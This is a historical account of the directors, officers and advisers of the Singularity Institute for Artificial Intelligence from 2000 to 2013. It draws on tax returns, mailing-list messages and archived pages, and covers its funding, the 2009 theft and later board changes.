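# Directors and advisers of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, 2000–2013

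## The institute and its founders' board, 2000–2003

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity that aimed to build an artificial intelligence more capable than any human and benevolent towards people. Its founders started it in July 2000, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in early 2013. The "Singularity" in the old name is the moment when technology first produces minds that surpass human ones. The institute reasoned that such a moment was likely to come and that its outcome would depend heavily on the structure of the first machine to exceed human intelligence, according to a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article that a blogger reposted in November 2005 under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005). On its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving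 Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on a reference wiki.

The founders meant to create this software themselves. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder who did the institute's research, described the long-term plan. The institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself, until it became the first AI to surpass humans. In an online discussion soon after the founding, the futurist Natasha Vita-More asked him whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," he replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." His co-founder Brian Atkins quoted the exchange in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* on 3 September 2000, and added that John Smart was already working on conferences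 and on studies of the Singularity.

### Directors, officers and advisers

A director of an American charity is a voting member of its board, which is legally responsible for the charity. An officer holds a corporate post such as president, secretary or treasurer, and may also sit on the board. An adviser has no vote on the board. SIAI had no formal body of advisers until it created an advisory board in October 2004.

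Job titles don't reliably show who had a vote on the board. An "executive director" runs the staff and a "director of research" runs the research, but neither title implies a board seat. A director may also use a title that doesn't mention the board. In November 2002 Yudkowsky signed a message, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), as "(Still a) Research Fellow of the Singularity Institute". The signature alone suggests he was an employee or a grantee, but he had called himself a director a few paragraphs earlier.

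### Tax returns and archived pages as evidence

The main formal record of who governed an American charity is Form 990, the annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which the public may inspect. The charity names its directors, officers and key employees on it, with each person's title, average weekly hours and pay for the year. The IRS's *Form 990-EZ* (2003), a shorter version that required much the same list, was open to organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and total assets under $250,000. SIAI was small enough to use the short form for 2002, 2003 and 2004. Neither form lists advisers unless they also hold another post, so a tax return cannot show who sat on an advisory board.

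Titles on the charity's tax returns do not always show whether a person had a vote on the board. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the news organisation ProPublica's online collection of those returns, lists Kevin Fischer in 2014 as "Director/Treas", meaning he was both a director and an officer. It lists Luke Muehlhauser as "Executive Dir.", which leaves open whether he had a vote.

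Dates are harder to establish because the list on the return covers a whole year. The 2015 list names both Muehlhauser, paid $27,083, and Nate Soares, paid $66,250, as executive director. Soares took over during the year, but the list does not give the day. The two amounts give a rough idea of how the year was divided between them. Unpaid directors have no such figures to compare, so one who resigned in February can look the same on the return as one who served until December.

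Archived web pages can narrow the gap. The Wayback Machine, a public archive, keeps dated copies of websites, and a charity's page about its people may name advisers as well as directors. According to Timelines, the earliest copy of SIAI's site dates from 14 September 2000, so no archived page covers the first weeks. Later copies were made at irregular intervals. For example, they show only that the institute's old web address began redirecting to a new one sometime between 16 and 28 June 2012.

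A small charity may take months to update its web page after someone resigns, so a name listed in March is good evidence that the person had joined by then, but weaker evidence that the person was still serving. For SIAI's first years, the best evidence on several points is a handful of messages that the founders posted to public mailing lists. The messages carry exact dates, and the founders had first-hand knowledge of the board.

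### The incorporation

On 1 September 1999, almost a year before SIAI existed, Yudkowsky asked how two futurist organisations, the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, had started (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, 1999). He wanted to know who had founded them, how large the first group had been, where the money had come from and how they had incorporated. He added that nobody should take the question as a promise. He then proposed creating an institution in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). In a note he later placed at the head of that document, he dated "the creation of the Singularity Institute" to July 2000 and called much of the plan obsolete.

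The institute was founded in July 2000, but the exact day is uncertain. Timelines gives 27 July, and the 2005 encyclopedia copy, *Yudkowsky*, gives 22 July. *Yudkowsky* is closer to the event and links to the articles of incorporation and the bylaws, so its date may come from those documents, but it is unsigned and anyone could have edited it. Timelines was compiled later but is fuller, naming three founders rather than two. The articles of incorporation would settle the question, but neither account reproduces them. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, gives only the year, 2000. The accounts do not conflict on the place. *Yudkowsky* puts the founding in Atlanta, Georgia, and the institute stayed in the Atlanta area until it moved to California in February 2005.

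At first, the institute could not offer donors a tax deduction. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that it had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and was now accepting donations by cheque or PayPal. It had therefore operated for more than eight months without appealing to the public for money.

### The first board

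Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the institute and are the only board members named in the early sources. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur. According to the encyclopedia copy, he had met Yudkowsky on the Extropy chat list, an online forum for futurists. Sabine Atkins went by the name Sabine Stoeckel when the institute began in 2000.

The 2005 encyclopedia copy credits only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins with founding the institute. A later copy of the same article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), also names Sabine Atkins as a founder and describes both Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. In November 2002, Brian Atkins wrote that "Sabine and I" would remain members of the board. Yudkowsky's description of himself as a director comes from the same message. This is firm evidence that all three were on the board at that date. It is reasonable to infer that they had held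 their seats since July 2000, because they founded the institute, and nothing contradicts this.

It is unclear whether the institute had a fourth director. Dmitriy Myshkin led the development of Flare, a programming language that the institute launched in July 2001 and had cancelled by 2003, and Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002, but nothing connects either of them with a board seat. The mailing-list messages are only weak evidence that there was no fourth director, because one who did little might never be mentioned. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for each year from 2000 to 2003, and these returns would name any fourth director. They would also show who served as president, secretary and treasurer, which is still unknown because the founders' messages do not mention those posts.

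### The messages of November 2002

The Atkinses were directors and also paid for the institute's research, which in practice meant supporting Yudkowsky. Their support ended in November 2002.

Brian Atkins announced in a short notice that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially because of "a long series of personal financial issues". They would continue to help in other ways and would stay on the board. He stressed that the reason was purely financial and that they still thought SIAI well worth helping. He wrote that the institute's plans and the donations in its main fund were unaffected, and that the only consequence was that Yudkowsky's research fellowship would need funding from elsewhere. Yudkowsky quoted the notice in full when he replied on 7 November.

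Yudkowsky then explained that the fellowship had paid him $24,000 a year and that the Atkinses had also given him rent-free living space on property they owned. He guessed that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year, which implies that he valued the housing at roughly $8,000 a year. He thought he could survive on $24,000 but would probably have to give up conferences. He was in no immediate danger because he had savings and an earlier major donor had promised enough to continue the fellowship for four months, from November through the end of February 2003.

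After that he planned to live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him enough mental energy to do some work on the Singularity. He said he would consider this a failure, because the work could not realistically be done part-time. He did not expect much from large foundations, because most had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and had committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". A small foundation controlled by one or two founders seemed more likely to fund the work, and individual donors seemed the most likely.

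The messages show that the institute had depended heavily on the Atkins household. The Atkinses had been two of its known directors, had funded its research and had been its researcher's landlords. After November 2002 they kept only their board seats, which they gave up at some later date.

### A director on a fellowship

The fellowship was part of the plan from the beginning. On 2 August 2000, within two weeks of either founding date, Yudkowsky wrote in *Research Fellowship rules?* (2000) that several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees if it could. It could instead hire him as a contractor or give him a fellowship, and a fellowship fitted his planned work, at least until the institute was ready for a coding project with several programmers. He asked the list whether the institute would have to withhold tax from his payments and whether he could deduct health insurance.

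Although the money was called a fellowship, it still created a conflict of interest, because a director who draws pay from a charity has both a personal stake in how its board spends money and a vote on it. The usual remedy is to have the matter decided without him by independent directors, who take no pay from the charity and have no disqualifying financial tie to it. SIAI was badly placed to do this. If the three founders were the whole board, it consisted of Yudkowsky, who lived on the fellowship, and the Atkinses, who paid for it and housed him. The Atkinses were not profiting from the institute, and in that sense they could judge his pay better than he could, but they were also part of the arrangement.

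While the Atkinses paid for the fellowship, other donors had little reason to object, since they were spending their own money on work they had chosen to support. Once the fellowship needed money from strangers, however, someone who gave to SIAI in general might find that a board including Yudkowsky had passed the gift on to him.

Yudkowsky explained in the November message that, because he was both a research fellow and a director, the institute could pay for his fellowship only with donations "specifically released by the donor to the Fellowship fund." He added that no law required this and that the institute had imposed the policy on itself.

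Under the rule, the directors could not vote to move money from the main fund to Yudkowsky, which fits Atkins's remark that the main fund would be unaffected. This protected donors, but only to a limited extent, because the rule governed where the money came from and did not address how much he should receive or who should judge the work. Since the institute had adopted the policy voluntarily, its board could presumably have dropped it. The institute later raised money for the fellowship by name. Between July and October 2004, according to the encyclopedia copy, *Yudkowsky*, a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" brought in $35,000, a little more than the $32,000 a year he had asked for in 2002.

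The tax returns show signs of the same policy. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an essay by a prospective donor with no affiliation to the institute, reviewed the returns for 2002 to 2009. The institute reported its early payments to Yudkowsky as grants for AI research and noted that, because he was also an officer, no public funds had gone into them. "Public funds" more likely means donations from the general public than government money, since his being an officer would be an odd reason to mention government money. That reading would make the note a formal version of the earmarking rule. The note is also the only evidence that Yudkowsky held an office in these years, and the essay does not name the post.

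The essay is inconsistent about when the grants ended. One passage dates them to 2002, 2003 and 2004, but according to another, Yudkowsky received his compensation as grants from 2002 to 2005. The institute switched from the short form to the full Form 990 for 2005, and a change in how it recorded the payment might explain the difference, but this would need to be checked against the 2005 return. The essay's text doesn't give the amount for each year, so it is unclear from the text whether his income fell after the Atkinses withdrew. From 2006 the institute reported all pay to its key officers as salary.

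## The advisory board, 2004–2013

The institute announced Tyler Emerson as executive director on 4 March 2004. That spring it was raising money for Yudkowsky's pay in small amounts. The May issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), introduced Emerson and thanked Jason Joachim, "the first major donor" to the appeal, for a pledge of $2,000. On 14 October the institute announced an advisory board with two members, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey joined before the end of the year.

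These dates come from one source, the 2005 encyclopedia copy *Yudkowsky*, which appeared little more than a year after the announcement, when the facts were still easy to check. Timelines has no entry for the board's creation, although it gives the exact day that a later adviser, Peter Thiel, joined. The exact days Kurzweil and de Grey joined are unknown.

### The first four advisers

Bostrom joined early in his career. His *CV* lists a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship from 2003 to 2005, and he became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre, only in 2005. Of the four, he has the clearest record of handling the Singularity Institute's research. He and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book for which Yudkowsky had written chapters in 2005. He also spoke at the first Singularity Summit, in May 2006.

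Peterson had co-founded the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a California nanotechnology organisation, and was its vice president for policy. SIAI already knew Foresight well. In 2001 SIAI had published guidelines on Friendly AI comparable to Foresight's guidelines on nanotechnology safety, and Yudkowsky had spoken at Foresight's 2003 gathering for senior associates. Peterson spoke at the 2006 Summit. She and de Grey also gave interviews for a ten-minute video that SIAI released with a fundraiser in May 2007, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).

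Kurzweil was the best known of the four. According to a notice by the Lifeboat Foundation (2005), he had developed the first machine to read print aloud to blind people and had founded nine businesses. He joined the scientific advisory board of the foundation, another futurist organisation, in October 2005. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had helped bring SIAI its early supporters, and in May 2001 his website, KurzweilAI.net, had published the institute's short paper *What is Friendly AI?* He gave the keynote speech at the 2006 Summit, which his website co-sponsored, and became a director in 2007.

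De Grey began his career in artificial intelligence before turning to the biology of ageing, in which he took a Cambridge doctorate in 2000. Edge's *Aubrey de Grey* describes him as chairman and chief science officer of the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that funds anti-ageing research, and as a member of the scientific advisory boards of "numerous organizations" in futurism and life extension. He spoke at the 2009 Summit.

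De Grey's own charity, the Methuselah Foundation, sought money from the same sources as SIAI. Fight Aging!, a blog about extending human life, called SIAI "probably the closest thing to a friendly competitor" that the foundation had. According to the blog's *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), the two charities shared major donors and some volunteers. Nobody seems to have objected to this overlap. The four advisers belonged to a small circle of futurist groups whose members knew one another and sat on one another's boards, so joining SIAI's advisory board probably committed them to very little.

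### Peter Thiel as adviser and donor

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and served as its chief executive, and by 2006 he was president of Clarium Capital, an investment firm. On 20 December 2005, SIAI opened a fundraiser in which he matched donations up to $100,000. He joined the advisory board on 13 February 2006, six days before the fundraiser closed, according to Timelines. The campaign raised $200,000, including Thiel's full match.

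According to *Singularity Institute*, the 2011 encyclopedia copy, the institute planned to spend this money on more full-time staff, another full-time research fellow and the Summit at Stanford University. Thiel co-sponsored the Summit and moderated it before an audience of 1,300.

Thiel backed a larger appeal in 2007, the $400,000 Matching Challenge. Fight Aging! reproduced a statement from the backer, without a name but evidently Thiel's, pledging $200,000 in matching funds and another $50,000 if donors met half of the challenge within the first 45 days. The institute's announcement thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural, so others may have put up part of the match.

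Thiel's known contribution that year was less than he pledged. *SIAI*, the prospective donor's essay on the tax returns, puts it at $125,000 for 2007. The challenge may have fallen short, or he may have paid some of the money in a later year. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. No source lists either man as an adviser, so a large gift did not automatically bring a place on the board.

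In October 2009, Forbes' *The Transhumanists* put Thiel's donations at more than $100,000. That was true but low, since the 2006 match and the 2007 gift already totaled $225,000.

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed several of the institute's staff. They told him that it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share between 36 and 50 per cent. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added by email that gross receipts had been $631,794 for 2009 and would be higher for 2010. If the past year's income was above the 2009 figure, Thiel supplied less than 40 per cent of it. Karnofsky published all of these figures as rough estimates. Expenses were about $500,000 a year, so Thiel's gift would have covered about half of them.

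Donations that large bring influence even without a vote. If Thiel had stopped giving, the directors would have had to cut staff or find another donor very quickly. A board in that position has reason to consider its largest donor's likely opinion before voting. Whether SIAI's directors ever did so is a matter of inference. The only conditions on record concern fundraising. Other donors had to give before Thiel's matching money was released, and they had to give quickly to earn the extra $50,000. Neither condition concerned the research or the choice of staff.

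Thiel and later his foundation remained important funders of the institute until 2015, two years after it changed its name.

### What a place on the board meant

SIAI was small, so a well-known adviser was an asset in itself. In April 2006, the Fight Aging! post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* praised the institute for growing from "a force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group under Emerson, and treated the recruitment of Thiel as "advisor and patron" as the high point of that change. It said Thiel's name carried great weight in "monied circles" because people there trusted his judgement of where technology was going.

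Emerson wrote to the blog to correct the impression that he had brought Thiel in by himself. He wrote that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's vision and objectives, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work". This is second-hand, and Emerson had every reason to say it, but Thiel's gift of $100,000 does suggest that he thought the work worth paying for. Below the post, a commenter who appears to be Emerson wrote that the institute needed "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy, and so on" before it could hire exceptional researchers. Famous advisers could help with at least contacts, awareness and legitimacy.

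People outside the institute sometimes read too much into the advisers' names. *Yudkowsky* described the founders' belief that people could build a self-improving AI within a few decades as controversial. It then named Bostrom and Kurzweil as prominent thinkers who supported the belief, and mentioned in the same sentence that both had joined the advisory board. Kurzweil had argued for something similar in his own books. Someone could agree that such an AI was possible without agreeing that SIAI was the right group to build it, but a reader could easily confuse the two.

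Speaking at the Summit was the advisers' most visible work. Four of the five known advisers took part in 2006. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Peterson spoke and Thiel moderated, but not as the institute's representatives. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement from April 2006, introduced Bostrom as a philosopher, Peterson as a nanotechnology pioneer and Thiel as the founder of PayPal and president of Clarium. It linked only one of the speakers it listed, Yudkowsky, to SIAI. Emerson likewise told Fight Aging! that the Summit was a Stanford event which the institute merely co-sponsored.

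Kurzweil and Thiel, the two famous advisers, later received more of the credit for the conference. When Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, took over the Summit in December 2012, it named them in a press release as the Summit's founders. If that is right, the two men gave the institute its main public event, but Singularity University had its own reasons to stress Kurzweil's part.

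There is much less evidence that the advisers gave advice. Luke Muehlhauser telephoned them after becoming executive director in November 2011. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that most of them were pleased to hear from him and said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before. He gave this as an example of how the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying".

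Muehlhauser was contrasting his approach with that of earlier managers, and he gave the advisers' replies as a single comic line, so his exact wording is weak evidence. But he was also admitting a failing of the organisation he ran, in public, to readers who included its donors. He wrote "most", so the institute may have consulted one or two advisers. Bostrom is the most likely exception, since an editor normally reads and comments on the chapters he publishes. That work was for his own book, however, and he could have done it without sitting on any board.

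In his February 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that many impressive people had loose ties to it, for instance as speakers at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that some did, and that the two biggest were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found nobody, and had become a donor.

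The two men the staff named were technology entrepreneurs who gave money, and no source lists Tallinn as an adviser. The staff did not mention Bostrom, the academic on the board, even though Karnofsky's main doubt was whether qualified people thought well of the research. This may only be because they were answering quickly. They told him that they were trying to publish in academic journals and to gain "more prestigious affiliations", which suggests that they did not think the existing advisory board was enough to answer his doubt.

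The doubt persisted through the year. In *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, a reader questioning Muehlhauser claimed that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and warned that this would hamper Muehlhauser's plan to recruit through professors. The reader cited no survey and named no academics, and Bostrom's decision to publish Yudkowsky's chapters counts against such a broad claim.

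### Later advisers and the change of name

Steve Omohundro, who studied self-improving AI, was an adviser by October 2007. He announced the seat on his website in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007), along with the recording of his talk at that year's Summit, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". The subject was close to SIAI's own research, so he was a more natural source of technical advice than Thiel or de Grey, but there is no record of whether the institute asked him for any.

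Ben Goertzel's membership is less certain. He was the institute's director of research from 2007 until he stepped down in 2010. In a biography he wrote in mid-2011, which the website LittleSis reproduces in *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Advisor) at Singularity*, he described himself as "Advisor to the Singularity University and Singularity Institute". He may have moved from the staff to the advisory board, or he may have used "Advisor" informally, and no list from the institute settles which.

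MIRI still had advisers after it changed its name in January 2013. A brochure that it issued in 2015 or later gives the title "research advisor" to Bostrom and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, and "general advisor" to Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT. The brochure does not mention an advisory board, so MIRI may have kept the role but let the board lapse. It also describes regular collaboration between MIRI's researchers and those at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, a closer working relationship than Muehlhauser had found with most advisers in 2011. By December 2024, MIRI's *Our Team* page used the heading "Spotlighted Advisors".

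| Adviser | November 2005 | April 2011 | 2015 or later | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Christine Peterson | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aubrey de Grey | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | As a director | No | No |
| Peter Thiel | Not yet an adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Steve Omohundro | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | No | No | Yes | Yes |
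| Max Tegmark | No | No | Yes | No |
| Victoria Krakovna | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns come from the encyclopedia copies and the last two from MIRI's brochure and team page. A "No" is weak evidence that someone had left, because the 2011 article gave only some of the members, the brochure covered "key personnel", and "Spotlighted" implies a selection. Omohundro, who was on the board in 2007, is missing from the 2011 article and the brochure but appears on the 2024 page. The institute also did not always keep its website current, and in 2006 Emerson admitted that some of the content was four or five years out of date. Thiel and de Grey had dropped out of MIRI's public lists by the dates shown, but it is unknown when either man stopped being an adviser or whether he ever formally resigned.

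## The board of directors, 2004–2013

The directors are harder to trace than the advisers, even though the tax returns name them. ProPublica's summary of the returns lists people only from 2014. For 2010 to 2013 it gives financial totals, and for earlier years it only links to scans of the forms. *SIAI*, the 2011 essay on the returns for 2002 to 2009, analyses pay and donations but does not name the directors. Evidence on individual directors between 2004 and 2013 therefore comes from other sources, and is missing for several years.

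| Year | Return | Senior staff | Directors for whom there is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Form 990-EZ | Tyler Emerson, executive director from March | None |
| 2005–2006 | Form 990 | Emerson | None |
| 2007 | Form 990 | Emerson | Ray Kurzweil |
| 2008 | Form 990-EZ | Emerson | None |
| 2009 | Form 990 | Emerson until early in the year; Michael Vassar, president from February | None |
| 2010 | Form 990 | Vassar | None |
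| 2011 | Form 990 | Vassar; Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from November | Vassar, Eliezer Yudkowsky and three unnamed donors; possibly Kurzweil |
| 2012 | Form 990 | Muehlhauser; Vassar until he left during the year | None |
| 2013 | Form 990 | Muehlhauser | None |
| 2014 | Form 990 | Muehlhauser | Edwin Evans (chairman), Kevin Fischer (treasurer), Matthew Fallshaw, Vassar, Yudkowsky (secretary) |

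Yudkowsky almost certainly kept his seat throughout, since he was a director in 2002, 2011 and 2014 and no source mentions a break. Nobody is on record as chair, secretary or treasurer before 2014.

### Emerson and the Atkinses

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director, and Emerson took the post in March 2004. The announcement, which Timelines quotes, made him "responsible for guiding the Institute" and described his focus as management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. It did not mention a seat on the board. Emerson stayed until early 2009, through the move to California and the first three Summits, and no source from those years records him as having a vote on the board.

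For most of Emerson's tenure, SIAI's tax returns may not show whether he sat on the board, because they would list him as executive director either way. The IRS redesigned the full form for 2008 and added a box to tick for each person who is a director, but SIAI filed the short form that year. Only the 2009 return would include that box, and Emerson served a few months of that year at most.

Brian and Sabine Atkins, the founders who had paid for Yudkowsky's early fellowship, said in November 2002 that they would stay on the board. No source gives the date they left, but if a 2011 description of the board is right, they had left by then.

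### The theft of 2009

Vassar introduced himself as the institute's president on 16 February 2009. In September Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, began an internship, and in November she discovered that someone had been taking the institute's money. Timelines bases its account of her role on her own statement from 2022. The 2009 return supports the date, describing a "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" discovered that November. Her account also fits her next jobs, as the institute made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April.

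The institute reported losing $118,803 to the theft, almost 19 per cent of its gross receipts for the year. ProPublica's figures for 2010 imply that the institute began that year with net assets of about $170,000. Without the theft it would have had about $290,000.

The accounts differ on who took the money. In the return, the institute blamed a contractor, but in its published reply to Karnofsky in July 2012 it blamed two former employees. A local newspaper's police log from December 2009, which Timelines also quotes, reported one arrest over a loss of $51,000. The institute may have learned of the second person, or the rest of the loss, only after going to the police.

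In 2012 the institute was still trying to recover its money through the courts. Commenting on Karnofsky's May critique, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had won stipulated judgments, which are court orders on terms that both sides accept, for much of the sum and was pursuing the rest. By July it had judgments against both people for the full amount but had collected only "several thousand dollars". Timelines gives no later figure.

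Muehlhauser wrote that there had been "so little monitoring of funds" that the stolen money was gone before anyone noticed. He arrived as an intern in April 2011, after the theft, which he misdated to 2010. He did not say who had been responsible for the monitoring. There is no account of what SIAI's directors knew about the books in 2009 or how often they met.

There had been smaller mistakes in the institute's returns. *SIAI* found that the 2006 return opened the year with $70,179 less than the 2005 figures implied. Later returns showed the expected balances, so the money was not missing. The 2009 return also put Yudkowsky's salary at about $95,000. He said this was too high because the payroll company had recorded his first month's pay for 2010 in the wrong year. Neither mistake suggests dishonesty, but alongside the theft they make it look as if nobody was checking the figures very carefully.

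### The board of 2011

A commenter in the discussion below *SIAI* said that by 2011 the directors were watching the accounts more closely. They could check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed transactions at monthly meetings. The commenter also reported "a major turnover" in the board, which now consisted of "three major recent donors, plus Michael Vassar and Eliezer Yudkowsky".

This comment is the only description of the whole board between 2002 and 2014, so this account relies heavily on it. It is undated, but another comment in the same discussion refers to an August 2011 conference as upcoming. The commenter admitted not knowing every detail of the financial controls but was definite about the five seats. The commenter did not name the donors, and mentioned the theft and the turnover together without saying that the theft caused the turnover.

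Vassar and Yudkowsky both worked for the institute. Their salaries were $60,000 and $80,000, according to notes of a February 2011 interview with its staff published by GiveWell (2011). The three donors could therefore outvote them on pay. Total executive pay rose from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011, then fell to $221,132 in 2013, according to ProPublica.

The institute's board once again included both the people who funded the work and the person they were funding, as it had in its first two years. Donors have a good reason to check where the money goes, a check the institute had lacked in 2009. But these donors could also vote, and three of them made a majority of the board.

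Kurzweil's place on this board is unclear. He had been an adviser since 2004 and became a director in 2007, and *Singularity Institute*, the encyclopedia copy of April 2011, still called him "one of its directors". If the commenter was right, he had already left, unless he was one of the three donors. *SIAI* does not mention him when it discusses the institute's large donors. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 mentions him only as a Summit speaker.

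The encyclopedia's sentence about Kurzweil also calls Vassar president, so someone had edited it since February 2009. That person could easily have updated one name and not the other. Most likely, Kurzweil left before or during the turnover and the article was out of date, but the returns for 2007 to 2011 would be needed to confirm when his term began and ended.

It is unclear whether Vassar joined the board when he became president in 2009 or later. He left the staff in 2012 to join Jaan Tallinn in founding MetaMed, a personalised medicine company, with $500,000 from Peter Thiel, according to a Harper's article that Timelines quotes. The 2014 return lists him as an unpaid director. He probably served without a break from 2011 to 2014, though he may have left the board and returned. His absence from the 2015 list means he had left by the end of 2014.

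### Criticism and the strategic plan

*SIAI* ends with the writer's intention to donate. Some readers were less forgiving about the theft. One called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation concerned with risks to humanity had failed to protect itself from such a mundane risk. Another thought that one failure of internal controls was evidence that more would follow. A reader asked for the civil complaint and learned that the case was criminal. The next request was for the police report and the contractor's contract.

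Another worry was that people who could not guard a bank account might not guard dangerous AI code either. Others answered that the institute ran its AI research separately from its other activities and that the rules for access to code would be much stricter. They were guessing about the rules, and at least one of them had no connection with the institute.

Muehlhauser largely agreed with the critics about the state of the organisation. He wrote in 2012 that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty."

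The strategic plan of August 2011 opened with a letter from Vassar and set out how the institute meant to improve. One part of it was to follow the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a website that rates American charities. This involved nine tasks:

- publish the tax returns and other evidence of sound management on a web page
- "grow to five independent board members"
- publish accounts audited by an independent accountant
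- publish a conflict-of-interest policy
- publish a whistleblower policy
- publish a policy on keeping records
- publish a policy for deciding key officers' pay
- publish a privacy policy
- list the board members on the website.

Only the second task would have changed who governed the institute, and the rest concerned what outsiders could see. The plan, which did not mention the theft, also called for employees to keep work logs that the board could read, and for lines of credit to cover the recurring weeks when the institute had too little cash to make payroll easily.

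The institute had not published audited accounts by the end of 2013. MIRI's transparency page lists an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015, and its first auditor's report is for 2016. In a review, the accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that do not make sense. An auditor also tests the figures against outside evidence, such as confirmations from the bank, which gives a better chance of catching a theft. The page lists no outside report on the accounts for any year before 2012, so the reviews were an improvement.

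The Institute almost certainly missed the target for independent directors too. The 2011 board had three at most, because Vassar and Yudkowsky were on the payroll. A large gift does not in itself stop a director from being independent. The 2014 return lists five directors, of whom Yudkowsky drew a salary and Fallshaw had joined only that year. Anybody who was on the board at the end of 2013 and stayed into January should be on that return. That leaves Evans, Fischer and Vassar as the only possible independent directors at the end of 2013, though it is not certain that any of them was in office then.

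The policies are harder to date. MIRI's transparency page has all five that the plan called for, including one on conflicts of interest, but not their adoption dates. MIRI's *Document Retention and Destruction Policy* gives the charity's name as "Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence", a name it never had. Somebody had probably taken a policy written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and replaced only the first two words, in which case the original was older than the change of name in January 2013. The conflict-of-interest policy may be as old, but there is no similar evidence of its date.

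The tax returns are on the same page. *SIAI* took them from outside databases in 2011, which suggests that the institute was not yet publishing them itself. It is unknown whether the institute was publishing them, or listing its directors on its website, by the end of 2013. The 2013 return would answer some of these questions directly, because charities must state on the full form how many of their directors are independent and whether they have written policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and records.

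### Edwin Evans and the directors of 2014

Evans was a major donor before he was a known director. MIRI describes him as a co-founder of Linc Global and lists him among the contributors who have each given at least $500,000. He was still on the list in 2026. The list covers every year since 2000, so it does not show how much he had given by the time he joined the board.

His only dated contribution is the Tallinn–Evans Singularity Challenge, a fundraiser that ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Evans and Tallinn offered to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $125,000. A full match would have raised $250,000 in total, about a third of the contributions the institute received in 2010. Timelines does not record how much the challenge raised or how the two men divided the cost.

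The first firm evidence that Evans was a director is the 2014 return, which lists him as unpaid chairman. The timing makes him an obvious candidate for one of the three "major recent donors" on the board in 2011, but major donors did not necessarily have seats. Tallinn was also a major recent donor, and no source calls him a director. Evans could have joined at any time from 2011 to 2014, and the date he became chair is equally uncertain.

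Between 2004 and 2013, the Institute sold the Singularity Summit and changed its name, decisions that a board would normally vote on. Yudkowsky was very probably one of the directors who approved them, and Vassar may have been another.

Fischer does not appear on the 2015 return, and there is no evidence of when he joined. Fallshaw, writing as matt on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that he joined the board in 2014, so he was not a director in 2013. He co-founded the company Bellroy and founded Trike Apps, which launched and hosted the original website of LessWrong, the online community that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts.

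Yudkowsky became chair in 2023, and the 2024 return still lists Evans as a board member.
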